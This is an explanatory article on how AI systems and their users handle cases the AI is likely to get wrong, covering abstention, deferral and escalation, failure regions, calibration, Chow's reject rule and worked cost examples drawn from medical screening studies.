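# Deferral, escalation and abstention: the actions that make knowledge of AI errors useful

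## The actions open to someone who doubts an AI's answer

Deferral, escalation and abstention are ways of handling a case that an artificial intelligence (AI) system is likely to get wrong. In abstention, the system gives no answer; in deferral, it passes the decision to a person; in escalation, the case goes to someone with more expertise or authority than the person who first handled it. Since the 1950s, engineers have designed machines that can decline to answer, but research on when a machine should hand a decision to a particular person is much more recent. People who work with an AI can now often learn where it tends to fail, but this knowledge improves a decision only if they can do something better than accept the AI's answer. Answering the case themselves is no improvement if they are weak on the same cases.

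Eye screening in Thailand illustrates the difficulty. Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina that can blind people with diabetes if nobody catches it early. Nurses photograph patients' eyes at check-ups and send the pictures to a specialist elsewhere. The country has about 200 retinal specialists for some 4.5 million patients, according to *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab*, an *MIT Technology Review* article of April 2020. For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) observed and interviewed nurses at eleven clinics trying out Google's image classifier, a program that sorts the photographs by signs of the disease. Most of the nurses felt able to tell whether disease was present but did not know how to judge its severity. One said, "I know if it's not normal, but I don't know what to call it."

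Suppose such a nurse takes a photograph in poor light. She knows that the classifier makes more mistakes on dark photographs, and she reads them badly too. She can accept the classifier's grade, which arrives within minutes and may well be right. She can override it with her own, though she has no reason to think hers is better. Or she can escalate by sending the photograph to an ophthalmologist. Nurses in the Thai clinics were already escalating without any AI. Some sent abnormal-looking photographs by instant message and usually had a recommendation within days, occasionally within hours. They sent normal-looking ones by email in batches, and the results typically took one to two weeks.

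The system itself can abstain by showing no grade for this photograph, or defer by passing the decision to the nurse or a specialist.

Writers in the field use these words loosely. The actions differ in who starts them, who makes the final decision, and what happens to the case if nobody decides. In the table, the frontline user is the person who first handles the case with the AI's help, here the nurse.

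| Action | Who starts it | Who ends up deciding | If nobody decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept | Frontline user | The AI, in effect | Does not arise: the AI's answer stands |
| Override | Frontline user | Frontline user | Does not arise: the user's answer stands |
| Abstention | System | Nobody, unless someone takes the case up | The case waits, drops out, or gets a default such as automatic referral |
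| Deferral | System | The person who receives the case, whether frontline user or expert | The case sits with that person |
| Escalation | Frontline user, system or a standing rule | Someone with more expertise or authority | The case sits in a queue, and the frontline user may have to act in the meantime |

Deferral and escalation can happen together, as when a system sends dark photographs straight to an ophthalmologist. If the system leaves the photographs to the nurse instead, it only defers. If she then messages the ophthalmologist herself, that is escalation but not deferral.

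Whether deferring helps depends on who receives the case. In *Predict Responsibly*, Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) imagine a model that detects melanoma but is very inaccurate on the non-pigmented kind. The model would naturally be designed to pass those cases to a doctor, but it should answer despite its uncertainty if the doctor is even less accurate on them. The nurse with the dark photograph is in the doctor's position, so deferring to her may lead to more errors.

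The last column of the table is easy to overlook because the usual statistics leave it out. *READY or Not* (2026), discussing business software agents, points out that a deferral rate does not show what happens to the deferred cases afterwards. Ruggieri and Pugnana (2025), in *Things Machine Learning Models Know That They Don't Know*, warn that those cases may be decided late or not at all. In the ranking and recommendation systems that *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (2026) covers, abstention often means falling back on a default ranking rather than passing the case to a person.

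Google's classifier abstained when an image fell below a set quality, and it rejected more than a fifth of the photographs taken in clinics. At first, an "ungradable" photograph led to an automatic referral, so the patient had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day. Nurses lost time retaking or editing photographs in the hope of getting them accepted. *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* (Beede, 2020) reports that the researchers then changed the rule so that eye specialists would review ungradable photographs alongside the patient's medical records before deciding whether the patient needed to travel. This changed only what happened after an abstention, and it spared patients unnecessary trips and missed work.

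Evidence suggests that many of the journeys were unnecessary. In *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, a trial within Thailand's national screening programme, 2,412 of 7,651 patients (31.5%) were referred for eye disease, low visual acuity or an ungradable image. Retina specialists read every image after the AI as a safety check. In *Barriers and Enablers Influencing the Implementation of Artificial Intelligence for Diabetic Retinopathy*, a review of such programmes, Tran, Estevez and colleagues (2025) report that these specialists agreed with the referral for only 387 of 602 referred images (64%). They attribute the disagreement to the AI classifying too many images as ungradable.

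An AI can also give an answer when it should abstain. *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings*, an Indian study, tested a classifier on 686 eyes. Human graders could not grade 50 of them, including 21 with cataracts. The AI graded 46 of those 50, so anyone relying on it for those eyes had no abstention to prompt a second look.

The actions open to someone who doubts an AI's answer depend on how an organisation has arranged the work. *AI, Meet Human* (Punzi, Pellungrini and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two arrangements. In one, a human overseer sees each machine answer and accepts or replaces it. In the other, an "orchestrator", more often called a router, assigns each case to either the machine or the person. An overseer can only accept or override answers unless somebody adds a route to an expert. A router makes deferral possible, but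 the person may never see the cases it assigns to the machine.

Another option is to leave every decision with the person and vary only what they see. *Should I stay or should I show?* (2026) takes this approach, and describes an earlier method (Ma and colleagues, 2023) that estimates, for each case, whether the person or the AI is more likely to be right. When the estimate favours the person, the method hides the AI's recommendation or shows it only after the person has made a judgement. Some decisions leave no time for a handover. Ruggieri and Pugnana argue that abstaining or deferring would do harm in a medical emergency or in collision detection in cars, and that the decision-maker should instead be given an estimate of how uncertain the answer is.

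### Failure regions, and how users hear about them

Dark photographs are a failure region for the nurse's classifier. A failure region is a describable group of cases on which an AI is much less accurate than it is overall. In *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021) give two reasons why a model does badly on some cases. The first is that the input lacks the information anyone would need to tell the possible answers apart, or that the type of model is too simple to capture the pattern. More training data of the same sort will not help in either case. The second is that the case is unlike anything in the training data, as when a hospital uses a model on patients younger than any it was trained on.

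Some groups of inputs can be described but are not worth a warning. *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues, 2025) measures a group by its share of all the model's errors and by its error ratio, the number of wrong answers in the group divided by the number of right ones. If a classifier makes 200 errors in total, including 40 on a group of 100 dark photographs, that group has 20% of the errors and an error ratio of 40/60, or about 0.67.

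Stringham and colleagues set the threshold at a ratio of 0.5, one wrong answer in three, and applied it to large language models (LLMs), the text-generating systems behind chatbots. Their tests included 4,900 school mathematics problems, each labelled with the skill it requires. GPT-3.5-turbo exceeded the threshold on five skills, which together accounted for 37.6% of its errors. The stronger GPT-4o exceeded it on one, which accounted for 11.2%. Both models are long out of date, but the comparison suggests that a better model may leave less to warn people about, with most of its remaining errors scattered outside any group that these labels identify. On a set of multiple-choice mathematics questions, GPT-3.5-turbo exceeded the threshold in every subject, so a warning would apply to all of them and would not help a user choose between cases.

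Most of the AI's answers in a failure region can still be right. If the ratio of wrong to right answers is 0.5, the AI is correct two times in three, so a person who overrides it throughout the region loses accuracy unless she is right more often than that.

Users learn about failure regions mainly through examples, rules and statements of accuracy. Examples leave people to draw their own conclusions, which many do badly. *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (Mozannar, Lee and colleagues, 2023) discusses the researchers' earlier procedure, in which participants had to describe the regions themselves. Only half did so accurately, and they performed significantly better than the rest.

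So they automated the description and taught people the resulting rules. Their method starts with cases for which they know the right answer, the AI's answer, people's unaided answers, and whether people relied on the AI when it was available. An algorithm places the cases in a mathematical space where similar ones lie close together, and searches for neighbourhoods where people would have done better to rely on the AI more, or less. A language model then describes each neighbourhood, and the algorithm refines the description using counterexamples. Each final description becomes a plain-language rule for when to use the AI or ignore it.

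Teaching such rules raised the combined accuracy of people and AI by 5.2% in spotting traffic lights in noisy images, but had no effect when people answered multiple-choice questions with an LLM's help. Stringham and colleagues suggest that accuracy can stay the same because a user may correctly judge that the LLM can't be trusted on a question but still be unable to answer it.

Stating accuracy is the simplest of these methods. Mozannar and colleagues gave participants a card describing how well the AI and people each performed. A system can also give a number for its confidence in each answer.

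### Calibration and complementarity

A confidence figure is useful to the extent that it is calibrated, meaning that stated confidence matches actual accuracy. If a classifier is calibrated, 80 of every 100 grades it gives at 80% confidence are right. But calibration is an average, so it can hide a failure region. Suppose a classifier gives 1,000 grades at 80% confidence, 900 for ordinary photographs and 100 for dark ones. If 760 of the ordinary photographs and 40 of the dark ones are graded correctly, 800 grades are right and calibration at that level is perfect. Yet the nurse who trusts the figure on a dark photograph expects twice the accuracy she gets. Knowing that dark photographs are a failure region gives her information that the confidence figure leaves out.

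Complementarity means that the person and the AI together do better than either alone. For example, the classifier grades 85 photographs in 100 correctly, the nurse 80, and the two together 90. This is rarer than one might expect. Mozannar and colleagues sum up a growing experimental literature in the conjecture Human + AI ≤ max(Human, AI), meaning that the team is no more accurate than its more accurate member. In principle, a team could beat that limit whenever its members err on different cases, because one of them would then be right and the team would only have to work out which. Where both err on the same cases, choosing between their answers cannot help.

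Escalating a case to a specialist does not always resolve it. In the study *Synergistic AI-resident approach achieves superior diagnostic accuracy in tertiary ophthalmic care*, remote ophthalmologists could not grade 76.9% of the images that an AI had found ungradable. A quarter of the patients had cataracts, which cloud the view of the retina for any reader. Sending images like these to a better-qualified person achieves little. The cases need to go to someone who can get more information, for instance by examining the eye directly.

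### From the rejection channel to the router

The oldest of these ideas comes from machines that read print. Chow (1957), in *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, applied statistical decision theory to reading worn or smudged characters. His design had one channel for each character plus a "rejection channel" for inputs that the machine should not try to name. His *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) gave the best rule for rejecting and related the error rate to the rejection rate. This became known as the reject option. In its standard form, every rejection carries the same penalty, whoever picks up the case and however well they handle it. In 2017 Madras and colleagues replaced that fixed penalty with the errors of the actual person who takes over. They called this learning to defer, in which a system learns from past model and human decisions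 to choose who should decide each case. Later researchers allowed for several experts with different strengths, so the system must choose which expert should take a case as well as whether to hand it over, as *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) explains. By 2026 Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, in *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer*, defined a learning-to-defer system from the outset as one that either predicts by itself or picks one of several experts. *When More Experts Hurt* (Liu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) shows that with several experts, unlike with one, training must also discover whom to trust, and that the model's own predictions can get worse as a result.

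## What knowing an AI's weak spots is worth under different sets of actions

Decision theory has a measure of what it is worth to a nurse to know that her classifier misgrades dark photographs: the value of information. Let loss mean the cost of errors plus the cost of whatever people do to avoid them. The value of a piece of information is then the expected loss of the best choice someone can make without it, minus the expected loss of the best choice with it:

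V = minₐ E(L | a) − Σₛ P(s) · minₐ E(L | a, s)

Here a is an action, L is the loss, s is what the person learns about a case from the information (for instance, that it lies inside the failure region), and P(s) is the share of cases with that value of s. The information lets the person choose a different action for each value of s, instead of having to take the same action in every case.

*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) defines the value of a signal this way and points out that it can't be negative, since a decision-maker can ignore the signal. It is also the most a decision-maker can gain from the signal, because someone who misuses the information gains less and may end up worse off.

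If the same action is best whatever s turns out to be, V is zero. *A Calculus of Discernment* (2026) gives an example in which a planner chooses between a message about safety and one about efficacy. The safety message scores 12 points with the first kind of audience and 4 with the second. The efficacy message scores 6 and 9. The audience is of the first kind with probability 0.6, so a planner who can't tell which kind it is picks safety and expects 8.8 points. A planner who can tell switches to efficacy for the second kind and expects 10.8. The information is worth 2 points because it allows that switch. If safety had been the better message for both audiences, the information would have been worth nothing.

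### A thousand cases

Suppose an AI handles 1,000 cases, 200 of them in a failure region, and every error costs 100. The AI errs on 5% of cases outside the region and 45% inside. The frontline user errs on 15% and 45%. A specialist errs on 3% and 15% but charges 20 per case. Withholding an answer costs 40 per case, for the delay and for whatever somebody has to do instead. Each action then has an expected cost per case:

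| Action | Outside the region | Inside the region |
|---|---|---|
| Accept the AI's answer | 5 | 45 |
| Override it with the user's answer | 15 | 45 |
| Withhold the answer | 40 | 40 |
| Escalate to the specialist | 3 + 20 = 23 | 15 + 20 = 35 |

Someone who can't tell which cases lie in the region has to treat them all alike. Accepting everything costs 800 × 5 + 200 × 45 = 13,000. Overriding everything costs 21,000, escalating everything 25,400 and withholding everything 40,000, so accepting everything is best.

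Now somebody describes the region. Accepting is still best for the 800 cases outside it, at a cost of 4,000. What the description saves depends on what else can happen to the other 200:

| Available besides accepting | Best action in the region | Total cost | Value of knowing the region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Override only | Accept or override (a tie) | 13,000 | 0 |
| Override or withhold | Withhold | 12,000 | 1,000 |
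| Override or escalate | Escalate | 11,000 | 2,000 |

The description is equally accurate in all three rows. It is worthless in the first row because the user errs as often as the AI in that region. If the user erred on only 30% of those cases, overriding the AI would save 3,000, and paying for the specialist would be a waste of money.

The specialist is worth nothing without the description, either. Sending her 200 random cases would raise the total from 13,000 to 15,480, because the AI would get most of them right anyway.

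Escalation stops being worthwhile when the specialist charges 30 per case, because her answer then costs 15 + 30 = 45, the same as accepting. In general, the break-even price is the fall in the error rate times the cost of an error, here 0.30 × 100 = 30. If an error cost 1,000, as a missed disease might compared with a needless referral, escalation would be worthwhile at any price up to 300. If the system can also withhold an answer at a cost of 40, escalation is the better choice only when the specialist charges less than 25.

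The description is also worthless when the specialist is very cheap. Below a price of 2, the best policy is to send her every case, so nobody needs to know where the region is. The description is worth most, 4,480, at a price of 7.6, where escalating everything and accepting everything cost the same.

These savings depend on the description picking out exactly the right cases. If it is too broad and also includes 100 ordinary cases, escalating each of those costs 23 instead of 5, which adds 1,800 and leaves 200 of the 2,000 saved. The specialist also needs time for all 200 cases, and each one she can't take reduces the savings by 10.

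### When the user and the AI err on different cases

The user and the AI each get 90 of the 200 cases in the region wrong, but these need not be the same 90. How much the user could save by knowing which of the two to believe depends on how strongly their errors go together. For two judges answering yes/no questions with error rates e₁ and e₂, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, write the share of cases on which both err as

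e₁e₂ + ρ√(e₁(1 − e₁)e₂(1 − e₂))

where ρ is the correlation between their errors: 0 if one judge's mistakes tell you nothing about the other's, and 1 (for equal error rates) if they always err together. The share on which they disagree is e₁ + e₂ minus twice that amount. With both error rates at 45%, the 200 cases divide as follows:

| Correlation of errors | Both wrong | They disagree | Saved by always knowing who is right | Saved by a cue that is right 70% of the time |
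|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40.5 | 99 | 4,950 | 1,980 |
| 0.5 | 65.3 | 49.5 | 2,475 | 990 |
| 1 | 90 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

So knowledge without a better action is not always worthless. When errors are independent, a fairly modest cue saves almost as much as the specialist does. But the user needs the cue as well as the description of the region, because the description applies equally to every case in it.

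Disagreement between the user and the AI is useful even without a cue. When two equally accurate judges give opposite answers to a yes/no question, each is wrong half the time, so accepting the AI's answer costs 50 on average instead of 45. If the specialist still errs on 15% of these cases, consulting her is worth up to 35 per case. A user who writes down an answer before looking at the AI's, and escalates only when the two differ, could therefore justify paying a specialist who is too expensive to consult on every case in the region.

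*A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (Peng, Garg and Kleinberg, 2024) shows that relative confidence is not a dependable cue for whom to follow, even when the user and the AI are both calibrated. Any rule that is reliable for every possible pair of calibrated judges amounts to always following the same one, except that it is always safe to follow a calibrated judge who is certain. The answers a calibrated AI gives with 80% confidence may be right far less than 80% of the time when the user disagrees, and a rule that uses only the two confidence figures can't detect this. The theorem covers only people who know nothing about how the AI's errors and the user's are related, and records of past cases make it possible to estimate that relationship.

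Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, had such records and gained little from them. They gave questions on general knowledge, long documents, factual claims and deception to GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, and to more than 420 people recruited online. On the 952 test questions, the model was right 68.9% of the time and a majority vote of the people was right 49.9% of the time. The model was wrong and the people right on only 8.9% of questions. The best rule for choosing between them by confidence reached 69.3%, but the study was far too small to confirm this 0.4-point gain.

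The 122 questions on which the model was least confident closely resemble the invented failure region. The model was right on 37.7% of them and the people on 35.2%. Someone who always knew which of them to follow would have scored 53.3%. Both were right on 24 questions, only the model on 22, only the people on 19, and neither on 57. The best confidence rule got five more right than the model alone, out of the 19 it could have gained by following the people. The 57 questions that both got wrong, nearly half the set, could only be passed to someone else or left unanswered. The people were not experts and some of the questions were graduate-level science, so experts might well have corrected more of the model's errors.

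Confidence was an especially poor cue on the deception tasks, where it did not separate the model's right answers from its wrong ones. Xu and colleagues did find differences between people and the model that can be put into words. In one set of conversations, people caught attempts at manipulation while the model caught technical threats. On a set of factual questions, people did well when a single search could settle the answer, and the model did well when the answer took several steps. A description of who tends to be right on which cases helps a user more than a description of where the AI is weak. But there may be no such differences to describe if people and the model fail on the same inputs, as they did on wildlife photographs in one experiment on deferral.

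### Reversing the answer

If an AI gets yes/no questions wrong more than half the time, the user can improve on its answers by reversing them, even without a specialist or any skill of her own. The AI in the example errs on 45% of the region, just short of that threshold. If it erred on 60% instead, accepting its answers there would cost 12,000 and reversing them would cost 8,000, which is 1,000 less than the user's own answers would cost.

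Reversing the AI's answer doesn't work for questions with many possible answers, because knowing that one answer is wrong doesn't identify the right one. Suppose the AI picks one of ten labels and is right 20% of the time. A user who rejects its label and picks another at random is right about 9% of the time, so she does better keeping the AI's label.

*Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (Cabrera, Perer and Hong, 2023) shows how people behave when reversal would work. The experiment recruited 225 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Each worker labeled 30 items in one of three tasks: judging whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, sorting satellite images into ten classes, or identifying birds from ten species. For each task, 25 people worked without AI, 25 saw an AI's answers, and 25 saw the answers with descriptions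 of where the AI was weak. Cabrera and colleagues later excluded 16 people for failing an attention check or scoring below 10%.

The researchers used a mock-up AI and fixed its accuracy in advance. It was right on 95% of 20 ordinary items, 40% of five items from one described group, and 20% of five from another. Its overall accuracy was 73%, but the researchers told participants it was 90%. The descriptions appeared only on the ten items in the two groups. For reviews, they took the form "the model is 20% accurate for this type of instance". For images, they named two classes and gave the rate at which the model confused them.

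| Task | Group with AI 40% right | Group with AI 20% right | Results in the two groups | Results over all 30 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews | Fewer than 50 words | More than three exclamation marks | No difference between conditions in either | People with AI and descriptions beat people without AI, but scored below the AI itself |
| Satellite images | Clouds and glaciers | Meadows and golf courses | No difference between conditions in either | No difference |
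| Birds | Cactus wrens and house wrens | Red-bellied and red-headed woodpeckers | Wrens: no difference. Woodpeckers: people who saw only the AI's answers did worse than both other conditions | People with AI and descriptions beat people without AI, and did better than the AI or people alone |

The woodpecker case is the one clear success. People could tell the two species apart unaided, but the AI's wrong answers misled them. The description corrected this by leading them to judge by eye, which was a better option than following the AI.

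The descriptions didn't help with satellite images. People were about 90% accurate on their own, and Cabrera and colleagues think people were already spotting and correcting the AI's errors in the described groups. Information that only confirms what someone is already doing has no value, because it doesn't change their choices.

The fake-review task resembles the 1,000-case example with override alone. Unaided accuracy was 56%, little better than chance, and descriptions brought no gain in either group. Cabrera and colleagues suggest that participants did not know "whether or not to override the AI when they knew it was likely wrong". Because a review is either genuine or fake, participants could have done better by reversing the AI's answer every time a description appeared. This would have scored 60% in one group and 80% in the other, with seven of the ten described reviews right instead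 of three. For anyone who otherwise followed the AI, it would have raised the score over all 30 items from 73% to 87%.

So a missing action can't be the whole explanation. Perhaps people who read a percentage don't think to reverse the AI's answer, or they are reluctant to choose an answer when they see no reason for it in the review. An instruction to choose the opposite would have tested this, but no group received one. The experiment could also have missed a modest benefit, because each result for a described group comes from about 25 people labelling five items each.

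In all three tasks, people who saw the AI's answers, with or without descriptions, did better on the 20 ordinary items than people without AI. Cabrera and colleagues argue that descriptions made people rely on the AI more where no warning appeared, presumably because its failures now looked predictable. If so, information about the region can also improve what people do outside it, with no specialist needed. The evidence for this is weak, because over all 30 items, adding descriptions to the AI's answers made no statistically significant difference in any of the tasks.

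Working systems probably have few cases where reversing the AI's answer would help. A developer who knows that a program usually gives the wrong yes/no answer for certain kinds of input can flip the output for those inputs before any user sees it. That mostly leaves users with inputs where the AI is unreliable but still right more often than not, or where there are many possible answers.

### What the person already knows

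Two judges are more likely to err on different cases if they use different evidence. Amin and colleagues define the marginal value of an AI to a person as the value of the AI's information and the person's combined, minus the value of the person's alone. Even an excellent classifier can have a marginal value near zero for an expert who reads the same X-ray in the same way.

Their model treats the evidence as a pool of separate clues, some of which the person has and some of which the AI has. The overlap is the share of the AI's clues that the person also has. If a classifier relies on ten features of a photograph and the nurse has noticed five of them, the overlap is 0.5, whatever else she knows about the patient. In this model, someone who allows for the overlap can only gain from seeing the AI's answer. Someone who treats that answer as an independent opinion counts the shared clues twice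 and becomes too sure of them. If the overlap is above one half and the AI is weak, that person does worse with the AI than without it.

Measured overlaps have been much lower than that. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,199 multiple-choice answers that people gave first alone and then with help from a language model. The overlap was 0.127 for Llama-3.1-8b, a small model from Meta, and 0.071 for OpenAI's stronger GPT-4o. It varied more by subject than by model, from about 0.20 in mathematics to 0.04 in physics and close to zero in moral reasoning. Most of the models' evidence was therefore new to the people they were helping. People's accuracy rose from 61% to 82% with help, even though they gave the models' evidence only about a quarter of the weight it deserved.

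Kong and colleagues also simulated the kind of cue needed in the 1,000-case example. When person and model disagreed, a rule picked the answer more likely to be right, based on the person's stated confidence and the model's accuracy on that question. With GPT-4o, the rule chose the model's answer in 92% of disagreements, compared with 70% for the real participants. This raised accuracy from the participants' 85.1% to 87.7%, below the 88.4% that GPT-4o scored alone. With the Llama model, the rule's accuracy was 1.4 points lower than that of the participants, who could read and judge the model's reasoning. The rule also used up to 50 of the model's earlier attempts at the same question, already marked right or wrong, which no user would have for a new case.

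Two AIs with the same accuracy can differ in how much they add to what a person knows. In *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-Making*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025) built such a pair for an experiment in which 421 people estimated house prices, first alone and then with an AI's estimate. People saw six features of each house, but the researchers disguised two of them as "Feature X" and "Feature Y" on altered scales, which made them hard to interpret. One AI used all six features, with some noise added to limit its accuracy. The other used only the four that people could understand. The two AIs' average errors were almost the same, at 14.3% and 14.5% of the price. But Guo and colleagues estimated that the best possible use of the first AI could cut the error of people's unaided guesses by 4.6 percentage points, compared with 2.0 for the second.

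Real participants got little of that difference. Averaged over the ways of presenting the estimate, the AI with more to add reduced their error by 6.2 points, and the other AI reduced it by 6.0. The gap widened to 6.9 against 5.3 when the screen highlighted the features through which the AI added something people lacked, which is close to a cue about whom to believe. An ordinary explanation, showing how much each feature had moved the estimate, helped no more than giving no explanation.

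In a second analysis, Guo and colleagues studied people trying to spot deepfakes, videos faked by AI. The AI's predictions held about 65% of the useful information available, and people's unaided judgements held about 15%. The final answers of people who had seen the AI's predictions held only about 30%, so they missed more than half of what the AI could have contributed. Knowing whether a face in the video flickered would have improved people's unaided judgements more than it would have improved the AI's predictions, and flicker is a simple thing to tell someone to look for.

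Two sources can also be valuable together even when neither is valuable alone. Amin and colleagues imagine a disease that affects one person in 1,000. A doctor and an AI each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people, and they rely on unrelated evidence. A flag from either one raises the probability of disease to only 6.5%, because healthy people far outnumber sick people. If both flag the same patient, it rises to 83.1%. If a clinic can only choose whether to start a risky treatment, a single flag doesn't change its decision and so has no value. If it can also order a cheap follow-up test, it might well do so at 6.5%, which would make the single flag valuable.

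## How a system decides to withhold an answer

In the 1,000-case example, the penalty was 100 for an error and 40 for withholding an answer, so withholding was better than answering in a region where the AI erred on 45% of cases. A working system has to decide case by case, without being told which region each case belongs to. It usually has only an estimate of how likely its answer is to be wrong. Most abstaining systems compare such an estimate with a threshold, though some language models instead say in words that they won't answer.

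### Chow's rule

Let p be the probability that the system's best answer to a case is wrong. If an error costs C and a right answer costs nothing, answering costs p × C on average. Withholding costs a fixed amount W. Withholding is therefore cheaper when

p × C > W, or p > W / C

If withholding an answer costs 40 and a wrong answer costs 100, the threshold is an error probability of 0.4, so the system answers only when it is at least 60% confident. Costs add up across cases and the cases don't affect each other, so choosing the action with the lower expected cost in each case also gives the lowest expected total. This threshold rule is Chow's rule, from *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*.

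For yes/no questions, *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) works through an example in which the penalty for withholding is 0.2 times the penalty for an error. The system answers yes when the probability of yes is above 0.8, answers no when it is below 0.2, and withholds in between. Probabilities of 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same action, so the estimate needs to be accurate only near the thresholds. The best answer to a yes/no question is wrong at most half the time, so withholding is never worthwhile if its penalty is more than half the penalty for an error. The research that *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* (2019) reviews assumes a penalty below that limit. With ten possible labels, the best answer can be wrong up to 90% of the time, so withholding may be worthwhile even when its penalty is above that limit.

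Some errors do more harm than others. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, account for this by having the system withhold an answer when the expected loss from its best answer exceeds the loss from withholding. Suppose the loss is 1,000 for a missed disease, 100 for a needless referral and 40 for withholding. The system should then answer "healthy" only if the probability of disease is below 4%, and "diseased" only if it is above 60%. It would withhold an answer for a patient with a 10% chance of disease, even though "healthy" would be right 90% of the time.

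### Coverage and selective risk

It is often hard to weigh withheld answers against errors, for instance when errors harm patients and withheld answers take up staff time. An organisation can instead set a target for coverage, the share of cases the system answers, or for selective risk, the error rate among those answered cases. It can cap selective risk and seek the highest coverage, or set a minimum coverage and seek the lowest selective risk. The second option suits a clinic whose specialists can read only a limited number of withheld photographs a week. Franc and colleagues proved that both targets lead to the same kind of rule as Chow's, which answers the cases whose expected loss is below a threshold. The rules differ only in how the threshold is chosen.

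In *ShiftGuard*, Gogulapati (2026) measured both quantities for a classifier that sorts small photographs into ten classes, such as cats, dogs and cars. It was right on 92.92% of 10,000 test photographs. Lower rows in this table require higher confidence. The last column applies the prices from the 1,000-case example.

| Coverage | Wrong answers given | Selective risk | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
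| 100% | 708 | 7.08% | 70,800 |
| 90% | 283 | 3.14% | 68,300 |
| 80% | 98 | 1.23% | 89,800 |
| 70% | 43 | 0.61% | 124,300 |
| 50% | 8 | 0.16% | 200,800 |

Withholding the 1,000 least confident answers costs 40,000 and avoids 42,500 in error costs, because 425 of them are wrong. Withholding the next 1,000 costs another 40,000 but avoids only 18,500, because only 185 are wrong. Selective risk keeps falling all the way down the table, so choosing a setting by selective risk alone would lead to the most expensive one.

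A perfect ranking would withhold the wrong answers first. With such a ranking, Gogulapati's classifier would make no errors at any coverage up to 92.92%, but it made 283 at 90%. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, trace this kind of gap to several causes, including inputs that lack information, models that are too simple, confidence scores that rank cases in the wrong order, and data that have changed since training.

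### Ambiguous cases and unfamiliar cases

Hendrickx and colleagues describe two kinds of withholding, each named for a cause of error. Ambiguity rejection is for cases the model can't settle, such as a very dark photograph. Novelty rejection is for cases unlike the model's training data, such as a photograph from a new type of camera.

A system usually detects ambiguity from the model's output. A classifier divides a total of 1 among the possible labels, and the largest share serves as its confidence. If it gives 0.50 to one label and 0.45 to another, the case is ambiguous. The same output can fail to reveal that a case is novel, because the classifier must divide the total among its existing labels even when the picture shows something else, and one label may get nearly all of it.

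Detecting novelty therefore means comparing the input with the training data. Ruggieri and Pugnana describe several methods. One estimates how common similar inputs were in the training data. Another trains a second network to compress and rebuild familiar inputs, then checks whether it can rebuild the new one. To keep a model from judging patients younger than those it had trained on, researchers used a score that flags a case when the data around it are sparser than the data around its neighbours.

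A novelty check can run as a separate filter in front of the model. Hendrickx and colleagues point out that developers can add such a filter to an existing system and that it makes the reason for withholding clear. But the filter uses no information about the model's mistakes, so it typically doesn't catch ambiguous inputs.

In Gogulapati's experiment, distance from familiar examples was a poor guide to ordinary errors. When the system answered only the half of the photographs closest to typical examples of their predicted class, 48 answers were wrong, compared with 8 when it chose the half by confidence and 34 when it used a score combining both. All the test photographs came from the same collection as the training data, so the experiment did not test how well distance detects unfamiliar inputs. The results suggest keeping a check for unfamiliar inputs separate from the confidence score,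 with its own threshold.

### Where confidence misleads

Chow's rule gives the best trade-off between errors and withheld answers only if the estimated probability p is correct. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows this and proposes a separate threshold for each class when the estimates are inaccurate. Inaccurate estimates are common. On a sample of 1,000 photographs, Gogulapati's classifier had an average confidence of 98.1%, which implies 19 errors, but it made 76.

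Recalibration adjusts a system's stated probabilities to match its measured accuracy. This helps with Chow's rule, because a threshold of 0.4 then corresponds to a real error rate of about 0.4. But Rabanser and Papernot show that the usual methods barely change how cases are ranked. If the order stays the same, the system withholds the same answers at any given coverage. In their tests, averaging the outputs of five separately trained networks narrowed the gap to a perfect ranking more than recalibration did, since averaging can change the order.

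Recalibration that uses only the confidence figure can't find a failure region either. The hypothetical classifier from the calibration discussion graded only 40 of 100 dark photographs correctly at 80% confidence. Under Chow's rule with a threshold of 0.4, it would answer all 100, because 80% confidence implies an error rate of 0.2. The real error rate is 0.6, so withholding the 100 grades would have cost 4,000 and avoided errors costing 6,000.

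Real models also fail often at high confidence. *Does VGGT Know What It Does Not Know?* (2026) tests two models that reconstruct three-dimensional scenes, using difficult pairs of photographs. Each model failed on about 35% of all pairs. On the half where each was most confident, one still failed on 12.2% and the other on 27.3%. When one of the models, VGGT, had similar confidence in a set of pairs, its confidence predicted which would fail little better than chance. A small program that read VGGT's internal signals predicted these failures far better, so the model contained useful information that its confidence didn't reflect. Overconfidence can also differ between groups of people. In *Socio-Conformal Calibration in Complex Survey Data* (2026), a model's average confidence exceeded its accuracy by 1.7 to 11.6 percentage points, depending on the group's ethnicity and education.

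A threshold that worked well can fail when the data change. Rabanser and Papernot tested cancer-detection models on images from a hospital that had supplied none of the training data. Ranking answers by confidence worked less well on these images, so withholding the least confident answers removed fewer of the errors. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports a similar problem with a Google system in the British National Health Service. In a trial run at 12 sites, where the system did not influence care, the researchers found a shift in the data and concluded that the system's decision threshold needed recalibrating.

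### Writing a known failure region in as a rule

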